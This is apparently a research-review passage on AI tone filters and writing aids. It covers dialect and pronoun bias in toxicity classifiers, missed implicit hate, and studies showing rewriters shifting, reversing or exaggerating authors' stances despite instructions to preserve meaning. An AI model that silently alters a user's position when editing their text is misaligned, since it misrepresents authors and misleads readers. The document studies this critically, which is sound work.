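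reward = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × appropriateness

The similarity score came from BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, so a synonym counts almost as much as the same word. The appropriateness score came from a classifier trained on human judgments. The setting *α* controls how far the model departs from the original to improve the tone. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the way it wrote before training.

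The team tested the results on 225 arguments and paid people to rewrite the same arguments. Human raters scored each version from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved the meaning. They also compared versions, which produced a ranking from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The table omits the sixth version, which the model wrote before this training.

| What the training rewarded | Made appropriate | BERTScore similarity (0 to 1) | Meaning preserved, by raters | Average rank |
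|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness only | 96% | 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Mostly appropriateness | 93% | 0.36 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Both equally | 83% | 0.47 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Mostly similarity | 37% | 0.81 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Human rewriters | 77% | 0.39 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

The raters noticed which versions strayed from the original but still preferred them. Although they agreed only moderately with one another, the pattern is clear. The model that preserved meaning best ranked last, partly because it left most arguments inappropriate.

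In one example from the study, a writer discussing abortion argued, in capitals and strings of question marks, that people who break an arm in a fight don't cut it off to forget the fight, and told anyone who disagreed to see a psychiatrist. The model kept the comparison and dropped the insult, but it also added that emotional scars are understandable, a concession the writer had not made. Readers of the rewrite would think the writer more sympathetic to rape victims than the original suggests. Some rewrites reversed the writer's stance, for example by changing "not" to "is".

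Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by training a model to propose separate edits, each within a sentence, that the author can accept or reject. During training, an edit earned its reward only if it passed three checks:

- The edited sentence had to stay about as close in meaning to the original as at least 99% of edits that people make to texts such as Wikipedia articles.
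- The edit could not make the grammar worse.
- The pattern of deleted and added words had to resemble the way people edit.

In one pass over the same test arguments, 92% of the new model's edits passed the check on meaning, compared with 57% of the changes made by the 2024 model that had weighted both goals equally. But the new model made only 42% of the arguments appropriate. GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, made 62% appropriate, and 94% of its edits passed the check on meaning, though its finished arguments differed more from the originals.

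The team then ran its model repeatedly on the model's own output. After 11 rounds, about 66% of the arguments were appropriate, but their BERTScore similarity to the originals had fallen from 0.74 to about 0.50. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the small changes added up. Checking only the latest edit would miss this drift, so tools need to compare the finished text with the author's first draft.

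When raters ranked four versions of each of 100 arguments, they still put the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time and the more faithful first-round version first 9% of the time. The 2024 model's version was even further from the original and came last 72% of the time, so raters were not simply rewarding distance from the original. Even so, a company that improved its filter by asking readers which wording they prefer could end up with one that pleases readers but misrepresents authors. Neither team asked the people who wrote the arguments whether the new versions still said what they meant.

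## Whose speech is flagged and rewritten?

Suppose two residents are equally angry that the council planned the Mill Street closure without consulting shopkeepers. One writes, "Nobody asked the shops." The other writes, "Ain't nobody asked the shops," in African American English, a dialect with more than 30 million speakers. The second sentence is no ruder, because the double negative is ordinary grammar in that dialect. But software that associates the dialect with hostility may hide or reword only the second complaint. Models learn this association mostly from the labels people gave their training examples.

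### Dialect and the people who label it

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review the research that exposed racial bias in hate speech detection. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters of several widely used datasets tended to label tweets with features of African American English as toxic. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive as other tweets. Raters who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from misreading. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

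Sap's team reported in 2022 that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. The choice of raters also affects whom a filter protects. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared reviewers who matched Reddit's users with reviewers who matched the general population. When three or five reviewers decided by majority, the Reddit-matched panels gave women about five points less protection from toxicity than the population-matched panels did, while the difference for men was under one point.

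In recent tests, AI systems still rate African American English as more toxic than standard American English. Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a widely used classifier gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 language models as labellers, and 18 rated writers of African American English as more toxic. All 19 also differed by dialect, in the same direction, when rating whether a text sounded angry and whether its tone was professional, two judgments that a tone filter also makes.

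It is hard to say whether the gap has narrowed, because the 2019 figure compares how often models flagged tweets, while Ghimire's compares average scores. The newer studies give no sign that it has closed. The gap may persist because developers have removed open prejudice more successfully than hidden prejudice. The University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" when asked directly, but gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions.

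Better software has widened the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on telling hateful uses of words from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The software did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

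### Reclaimed slurs and accounts of racism

Some groups reclaim slurs aimed at them, using the words to express pride or friendship. A classifier that judges a text by its vocabulary can't distinguish this from an attack. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a term raises a sentence's toxicity score because it appears mostly in toxic training examples. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, although they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They also cite a study in which many accounts of prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

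Language models still often judge posts containing slurs differently from members of the communities those slurs target. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems' agreement with the majority of labellers ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Almost every system scored below zero on the slur against Black people.

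About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions. Another system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than posts between people.

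More explicit rules helped less than they seemed to. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break its policy, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient towards both but no better at distinguishing them.

These results are less damning because the models are older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and because the standard they had to meet is unsettled. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among its 21 labellers, members of the same community agreed only slightly more often than they would have at random (0.06 to 0.21 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). The labellers also judged the slurs on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, which software usually can't know.

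A study of real posts from a neighbourhood social network found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, also disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such posts flagged thought worse of the community and their place in it. A tone filter that hid these posts would remove evidence of the hostility it is meant to reduce. Rewording the community's guidelines made people less likely to silence those who described racism.

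### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found that language models also mistake addressing someone for hostility, so they penalise a kind of message that everyone writes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

Among comments in the Civil Comments archive that human raters considered non-toxic, the model Haiku flagged 12% of those without any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, wrongly flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

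Comments that address someone as "you" might also be ruder in other ways, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. In clearly harmless replies at least two levels down a thread, changing "you" to the third person cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. The other six language models had the same bias. When each flagged as many comments as the human raters had, they flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless comments with none.

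The error grows as a conversation develops, because replies address people more often than opening comments do. A form of "you" appeared in 23% of harmless comments that opened a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's labels therefore made toxicity appear to rise by about 4.7 percentage points by the fifth level of replies, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made the distortion worse. Asking it for a score from 0 to 100 and flagging only as many comments as the humans did removed about two thirds of the distortion.

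Debate consists largely of addressing other people, so this bias could do more damage than its size suggests. A filter with this bias is more likely to hide the shopkeeper's question to Tom, "Have you thought about where the vans would go?", than the same question put to the neighbours, "Has he thought about where the vans would go?", even though Tom can answer only the first. An author-side tool with the same bias would nudge people to talk about their opponents instead of to them.

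### Rewriting everyone into one register

A reader-side tool can treat speakers unequally even if it doesn't score their words, because the model that rewrites them tends to write in a particular style. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from language models' training data. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections.

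Later training adds to the imbalance. Developers use reward models, programs that score possible answers, to teach a language model which wording people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English. The models also often gave the African American Language texts lower scores.

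*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar preference in six open models, which favoured continuing a text in standard English even when it began in the dialect. The strongest trigger was the double negative, as in "ain't nobody". A rewriter with this preference would correct the second resident's grammar even though the sentence contains no insult. Telling it not to may not be enough, because prompting did less to preserve the dialect than a method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes. That method improved the match to the dialect about twice as much as the best alternative.

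The results show that a rewriter can remove more than hostility, and that some writers would lose more of their voice than others. They do not measure how often a tone filter would erase dialect, because these models were continuing texts rather than softening them.

### Who benefits from rational and civil style

Better training data could reduce many of these errors, but Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, argue that unequal treatment would remain. They start from a review of 171 publications on AI and online deliberation, most of which focused on making discussion more rational or civil, and few on making it more equal.

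Developers often measure rationality with argument mining, in which software looks for claims and the reasons that support them. It may discard stories, questions and simple agreement. If the shopkeeper writes, "My mother opened this shop when I was six, and the van has come at ten ever since," the software may find no argument, although the planners could learn a lot from the comment. People with more education have had more practice at arguing formally, so a tool that promotes formal arguments promotes their comments.

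Carstens and Friess argue that a classifier could detect every vulgar word accurately and still hold some speakers to a standard of civility that other people set. In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him", and the linguist William Labov found that Black teenagers traded ritual insults to bond and to show verbal skill. People whose comments keep getting flagged may censor themselves or stop contributing, and the resulting drop in flagged comments would make the tool look successful. Carstens and Friess call it "objectionable indifference" when developers ignore such predictable effects on disadvantaged groups.

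Their argument is theoretical. They don't measure how many people civility tools have silenced, and hostility can silence the same groups. Their objection also applies much more strongly to hiding or ranking speech than to helping people write.

The opposite argument is that AI can give everyone a style that used to require years of education. Someone writing in a second language may type "You must change the delivery rule" because they don't know a gentler phrase, and native speakers may take it as an order. A tool that suggests "Could you change the delivery rule?" would make readers more receptive to the same point. Carstens and Friess themselves mention AI that simplifies difficult text and chatbots that encourage quiet participants to speak. AI conversation starters had a similar effect in the experiment by Møller and colleagues.

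That is only indirect evidence that less practised writers would benefit. The two arguments are compatible if the tool is optional, since a writer can then choose when to adopt the expected style. But if a platform also hides comments that don't match that style, people must use the tool to be heard, and it would be least reliable for speakers whose dialect the model handles worst.

### Intolerance in polite words

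Filters that are too strict with some speakers can be too lenient with others. A search for rude words would miss the polite comment that would deny foreign-born residents a say in Mill Street. The closest thing to a test of such comments uses implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs, for example by claiming that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin.

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. One test used ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate and harmless statements about the same groups. Another used Civil Comments, whose hostility is more explicit. Each sample was half hateful and half harmless.

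| Service | Implicit hate missed | Harmless statements flagged | Explicit hate missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 2% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 3% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the implicit hate. OpenAI's service did best in that test, but it missed 53% of a third collection, made up of real posts containing stereotypes, which was almost as many as Perspective missed. The hate speech that gets through therefore depends heavily on which software a site uses. The Annenberg School for Communication reports a similar finding from Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, who gave several AI systems the same hate speech and found that some flagged what others accepted.

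Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, in private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments, and only 6.8% of those in two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod removed all of those messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

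Newer models are better at recognising intolerance. In Herrmann and colleagues' study of memes, GPT-5.1 missed 16% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21% of the tolerant ones. Two smaller open models missed 36% and 52% of the intolerant memes, even after training on labels that separated intolerance from rudeness. Most of the intolerant memes were also rude, so these models might miss more intolerance when it is expressed politely.

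The labels can also miss political intolerance. Herrmann's team classed 63 memes as politically intolerant, for example because they denied opponents any legitimate place in politics. Only 35% of these carried the "hateful" label in the original collection, so a model trained on that label would learn to leave most of them unflagged.

Softening can make this worse when the rewriter cleans up the wording but keeps the proposal, as GPT-4o-mini did with the tweet about the island. Intolerance that a filter would have caught can then become the polite kind that filters tend to miss.

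## Does the AI push opinions while it changes the tone?

A tone filter that treats every dialect alike could still bias a debate if its rewrites favoured one side. For example, a tool might turn the shopkeeper's "Closing Mill Street will ruin us" into "Closing Mill Street may bring some challenges", but leave a supporter's "Closing Mill Street will save lives" alone. Both sides would sound polite, but the councillors would read a weaker case against the closure than the shopkeeper made.

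When one company's model edits posts for a whole platform, any lean it has affects every argument on the site. Researchers have looked for such leans in edited posts, opinion essays, news summaries and the comments of a large political forum, and have found several, not all in the same direction.

### Rewrites that favour one side

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short texts that people had written on 13 contested subjects. The models had to improve tweets, polish them or make them more engaging, and turn single-sentence arguments into posts. They had standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

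Five classifiers together then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. They put 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The difference between a text's scores before and after editing shows which way the editing model moved it.

Google's Gemma-3-12b consistently shifted the tweets against atheism and in favour of every other subject, including feminism and abortion. The other models leaned in much the same directions, except on a few subjects where a model had no clear lean.

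The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, since few users would knowingly post one. But these reversals were common, and most went in the direction of the lean. The table shows how often Gemma and gpt-5.6-luna, a newer OpenAI model, moved a text from one side to the other.

| Subject | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
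| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Some reversals came from missed sarcasm. One tweet called summer ice cracks "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag about a climate hoax. A model from the French company Mistral rewrote it as an earnest warning with the hashtag #ClimateAction. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote another tweet, which cheered on a woman for opposing abortion, as a tribute to her courage with the hashtag #ProChoice.

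Authors would probably catch those, but they are less likely to object to a rewrite that makes them sound keener on their own side. In one example, a woman wrote wearily that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. Llama's rewrite said she was proud to stand up for that world and "unapologetically beautiful". Her score for feminism rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

A model's stated opinions do not reliably predict how it will edit. The correlation between the two was only moderate (0.41), and on atheism the models gave favourable answers but edited posts to be less favourable.

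Part of the lean may come from a habit of replacing complaints with enthusiasm, rather than from politics. That would explain why Gemma moved posts in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which party loyalty would not. The habit can't explain the results on the death penalty. Some of the scores are also odd. A tweet by someone nervous about becoming a vicar was scored as opposing atheism, and the score fell further when the rewrite asked for prayers, although neither version mentioned the person's views on atheism.

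Tsirtsis and colleagues did not ask human readers to check the shifts, and none of their prompts asked a model to remove hostility. A tool that only softens insults might shift the opinions in a text less, or in a different direction. But the experiment is good evidence that telling a model to preserve meaning does not make its edits neutral.

### How a small push could spread

A lean too small to notice in one post could still matter if people form their opinions partly from what others write. Tsirtsis and colleagues explore this by adding an AI to a mathematical model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

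Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by mixing the one they started with and the opinions they see in other people's posts:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ* *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *λ* measures stubbornness, the weight people keep on their starting opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of the remaining weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function *f* is the AI, which changes an opinion *x* before others see it:

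*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

The number *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards *ν*, and pulls harder when *m* is smaller.

Suppose everybody in town starts undecided on the Mill Street closure, at 0.5. Let *λ* be 0.2, *m* be 0.9 and *ν* be 0.8, so the AI leans towards the closure.

1. People post their opinions, and the AI changes each 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. One message has moved by 0.03.
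2. People read these posts and form a new opinion of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524.
3. They post again. The AI turns 0.524 into about 0.552, and their next opinion is 0.541.
4. After another round they are at 0.554. The steps keep shrinking until the new opinion equals the old one, which happens when *x* = 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08), or *x* ≈ 0.586.

The group has moved by 0.086, almost three times as far as the AI moved one message. The shift grows because each round of posts starts from opinions that earlier edits have moved. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose fixed opinion slightly influences everyone. In this town, that opinion is 0.8 and its weight is 0.08.

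In general, the group's shift divided by the average shift in one round of messages is (1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)). If the townspeople were more stubborn, with *λ* at 0.5, the ratio would be 0.91, so the group would shift slightly less than the average message does in one round. If they had almost no attachment to their starting opinions, they would end up close to the AI's 0.8.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions:

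- The same AI edits every post, and its lean never changes.
- People always move towards what they read. They never dig in or become suspicious.
- Everyone is equally stubborn, and everyone has the same total influence on others.
- Nothing else reaches them, such as news, a public meeting or a talk with a neighbour.

The team relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links. Only some users had AI edit their posts, users varied in how stubborn they were, and the edits followed the pattern Gemma had shown on real posts. When 60% of users had the tool, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off push. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

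Those simulations gave people their starting opinions at random, although real users tend to follow people who agree with them. They still assumed that people average the opinions they read. They show how far a lean could spread if that assumption holds, but they provide no evidence that it does.

### A lean that comes from the platform's instructions

Platforms can also bias an AI through the instructions they write for it. X has a button, "Explain this post", that asks the chatbot Grok for background on a post. The explanation affects how readers interpret the post, though it isn't a tone filter, because it appears beside the post instead of changing it. X published the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them on Grok themselves.

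The researchers used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, all from 2016. Grok produced 1,170 background claims about them, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted the claims by stance. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of the claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and only 4% opposed it. After the researchers adjusted for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

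The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Most of the gap came from the guideline for Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who approves.) Without that guideline, the lean was no longer statistically significant.

The audit covers one subject and a small set of old posts, and it tested a copy of the feature rather than the live button. Still, it isolates a cause, which studies of finished products rarely do. A platform could bias a tone filter in the same way with one sentence, perhaps without meaning to, and its users would have no reason to suspect it.

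European law would probably not prevent an AI writing aid from shifting the opinions in posts it edits, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues. The AI Act's strictest election rules cover systems whose makers intend to influence votes, and a writing aid has another purpose. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce risks to civic debate, but it is unclear whether a court would count a slight lean in edited posts as such a risk.

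### Stronger opinions and a different author

AI help can also make writers sound surer of the opinions they already hold. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested whether AI help made people seem more extreme, in a study of 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in Britain. The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme.

In the main experiment, 1,501 people each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from one of these, which participants could edit until it matched their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

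Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 more confident, 23.4 more informative, 9.6 more optimistic and 3.7 less angry. The odds of readers placing them in a higher education band were about five times as high, and the odds of readers taking them for native English speakers were four times as high. All three models changed impressions in similar ways.

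The effects were smaller when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph, as a tone filter would. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change was 6.0 points when the AI "improved" a paragraph and 10.5 points when it had only a number to work from.

Writers who sounded unsure changed most with AI help. Those who sounded less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points of confidence, while those who sounded more confident than 90% gained 2.6. A shopkeeper who writes hesitantly in a second language would therefore get a fairer hearing from readers who judge people by their prose. But everyone would also sound equally sure, so the councillors could no longer tell a resident with a firm view from one who had barely thought about it.

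In one of three attempts to correct this, the researchers warned 499 writers about the distortions, but this made no reliable difference to how often the writers edited or preferred the AI text. In another, they added an instruction telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance. This cut the gain in extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only a more elaborate method worked. The AI wrote several versions, and programs trained on the earlier ratings picked the one they predicted would seem about as extreme as the writer's own paragraph. This reduced the gain to 3.4 points. The method also made writers seem less clear and confident than the ordinary AI text did, and the share who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that wants people to use its tool has little reason to adopt it.

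Two further experiments in June 2026 tested whether these impressions affect readers' trust and opinions. In a game with real money, 802 readers could entrust up to 20p to the author of a paragraph, and they gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more than unassisted ones. In the other experiment, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. This advantage rose to 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and there was no clear advantage where it had changed them least.

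That pattern suggests the distortions themselves persuade people. Weak originals may also explain it, because AI changed impressions most when the human paragraph was poor. The experiments also used essays on assigned subjects, so they can't show whether an angry comment would gain as much from a calmer rewrite.

### When AI both writes and reads

A comment could soon pass through AI twice, if one tool helps the author write it and another condenses it for the reader. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested whether a position stays the same through both steps. They gave a model one of 112 debate proposals and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and chose the position it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each combination.

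None of the nine models recovered the right position more than 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The table shows the rates for three of them.

| Position the model had to argue | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96.2% | 99.6% | 85.7% |
| Agree | 59.9% | 14.7% | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 80.0% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | 16.8% | 13.6% | 64.2% |
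| Disagree strongly | 90.3% | 98.2% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions but almost never preserved mild ones. It turned mild agreement or disagreement into strong in a third of all its trials, and did the reverse in 0.2%. A resident with slight doubts about the closure would appear firmly opposed to it.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which this happened. Nine people read 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about the claim "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model was asked to agree mildly, most readers thought all 20 arguments disagreed with the claim, so the writing had reversed the position. When it was asked to disagree mildly, people read the arguments correctly, but GPT-5.4 read them as strong disagreement. The check covers only one claim, and because that claim is about AI, a model might be an unusual judge of it.

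Showing GPT-4o-mini examples, shuffling the options and telling it to check its work made little difference. GPT-5.4 improved from 59% to 78% when it had to review its work as an outsider would and had more time to reason.

The test is harsher than most real uses because the model had to invent a whole argument from a label such as "disagree". A filter that starts from the shopkeeper's own words has much more to preserve, so the results apply more directly to tools that write replies on someone's behalf.

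### Summaries that pull towards the middle

AI news summaries weaken partisan positions. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets of the left, centre and right. They had the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise each article.

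On average, the original article supported 83% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The summaries toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, and added anger in only 2% of the others. They weakened the political slant of about three in ten slanted articles, and kept about 95% of neutral ones neutral.

The browsers softened some partisan positions more often than others.

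| Article's attitude | Articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

Praise of Republicans lost its force nearly twice as often as criticism of them. Edge had the largest imbalance, weakening the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how the articles express their attitudes. A summary drops a journalist's loaded adjectives but keeps the criticism an article reports, because that criticism is part of the news. Even so, someone who read only the summaries would see less support for Republicans than the articles contained.

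Language models made most of these political judgments. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, they matched human labels 80% to 92% of the time. The study did not measure what readers concluded. It covered news articles rather than comment threads, but a thread summariser such as The Politer does a similar job, so it may have a similar imbalance.

The contrast with the writing tools probably comes from the task. AI makes an opinion piece more persuasive when asked to help write it, and produces detached text when asked for a summary. A platform that offered both would strengthen each resident's opinion during writing and weaken it in the summary others read, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

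### Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for such effects in 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,000 people in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They conclude that after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, while hostility fell slightly.

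The researchers measured political slant by vocabulary. Phrases that Democrats used more in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence", counted as liberal, and phrases that Republicans used more, such as "voter id laws", counted as conservative. Each comment got a score from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They measured hostility by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate".

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the time of year, they compared the three months before and after November 30, 2022 with the same months a year earlier. The last column below shows their estimate of the effect, which is the change around that date minus the change around the same date the year before.

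| Authors and measure | Change in winter 2021–22 | Change in winter 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning, slant | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning, slant | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal-leaning, hostility | −0.0002 | −0.0041 | −0.0039 |
| Conservative-leaning, hostility | −0.0002 | −0.0045 | −0.0043 |

The shifts in slant are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues say they are enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but at least half of all comments scored exactly zero, so even a tiny change moves a comment past many others. Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. A separate toxicity score fell by less than 0.01, which was significant only at the 10% level.

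The table also shows a serious problem with the result on slant. Neither group's vocabulary changed much in the winter when ChatGPT appeared. The estimate comes almost entirely from the winter before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The way the researchers sorted commenters could have caused that drift. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months for the earlier winter. Someone who happened to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn counted as a liberal, and would tend to look less liberal afterwards even if their views hadn't changed. This distortion should be greatest for people who commented rarely, because a few comments are a poor guide to someone's politics. The estimated polarization was about four times as large among them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to heavier use of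 ChatGPT.

They also repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no polarization. Those tests make the 2022 elections or a longer trend less likely explanations for the result, but they do not show why the wording barely changed in the months that matter.

The evidence for a fall in hostility is stronger, since hostility did drop in the winter after ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues also found the drop among comments they judged to be human-written, and they suggest that people adapted to a politer forum. But the months before the release included the campaign for the November 2022 elections, while the same months of 2021 had no national campaign. Hostility may have dropped because the elections were over, which would affect comments by both people and AI.

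Their test for AI is also weak. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 and counted the 30% of comments it rated least human as AI-assisted, including comments from before ChatGPT existed. The detector gave one comment a 13% chance of being human when its author said ChatGPT had written it, and at least a quarter of all comments scored lower.

Replies that looked AI-assisted moved away from their writers' usual slant and towards that of the post they answered. This strengthened the shared view when both people were on the same side, and brought the reply closer to the other side when they were opponents. The pattern fits the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever text they receive.

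However, the comments that looked AI-assisted were also longer, and longer replies may repeat more of a post's phrases. A conservative who writes "your gun violence figures are wrong" gets a liberal score for using the phrase "gun violence", even though they are disagreeing. AI-written replies could plausibly cause the echo, but the vocabulary measure can't confirm that they do.

### Why views did not move in paired chats

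In the gun-policy chats that Argyle and colleagues ran, AI suggestions improved the conversation without changing either person's views on gun laws. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that AI editing pushes opinions, because most of the studies measured different things. Argyle and colleagues asked people for their views, while the studies of edited posts and of Reddit measured the opinions expressed in the text. Wang and colleagues stress that their results describe comments and not beliefs. A post can express a stronger opinion than its author holds, and readers can misjudge the author's views without changing their own.

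In the persuasion experiment, AI writing did move opinions, by 1.41 points more than human writing. Measuring so small an effect took almost 8,000 readers, and a trial with 1,574 people could easily miss it. The gun-policy assistant may also have had less of a lean to pass on, because it only reworded users' own messages and they could reject the new wording.

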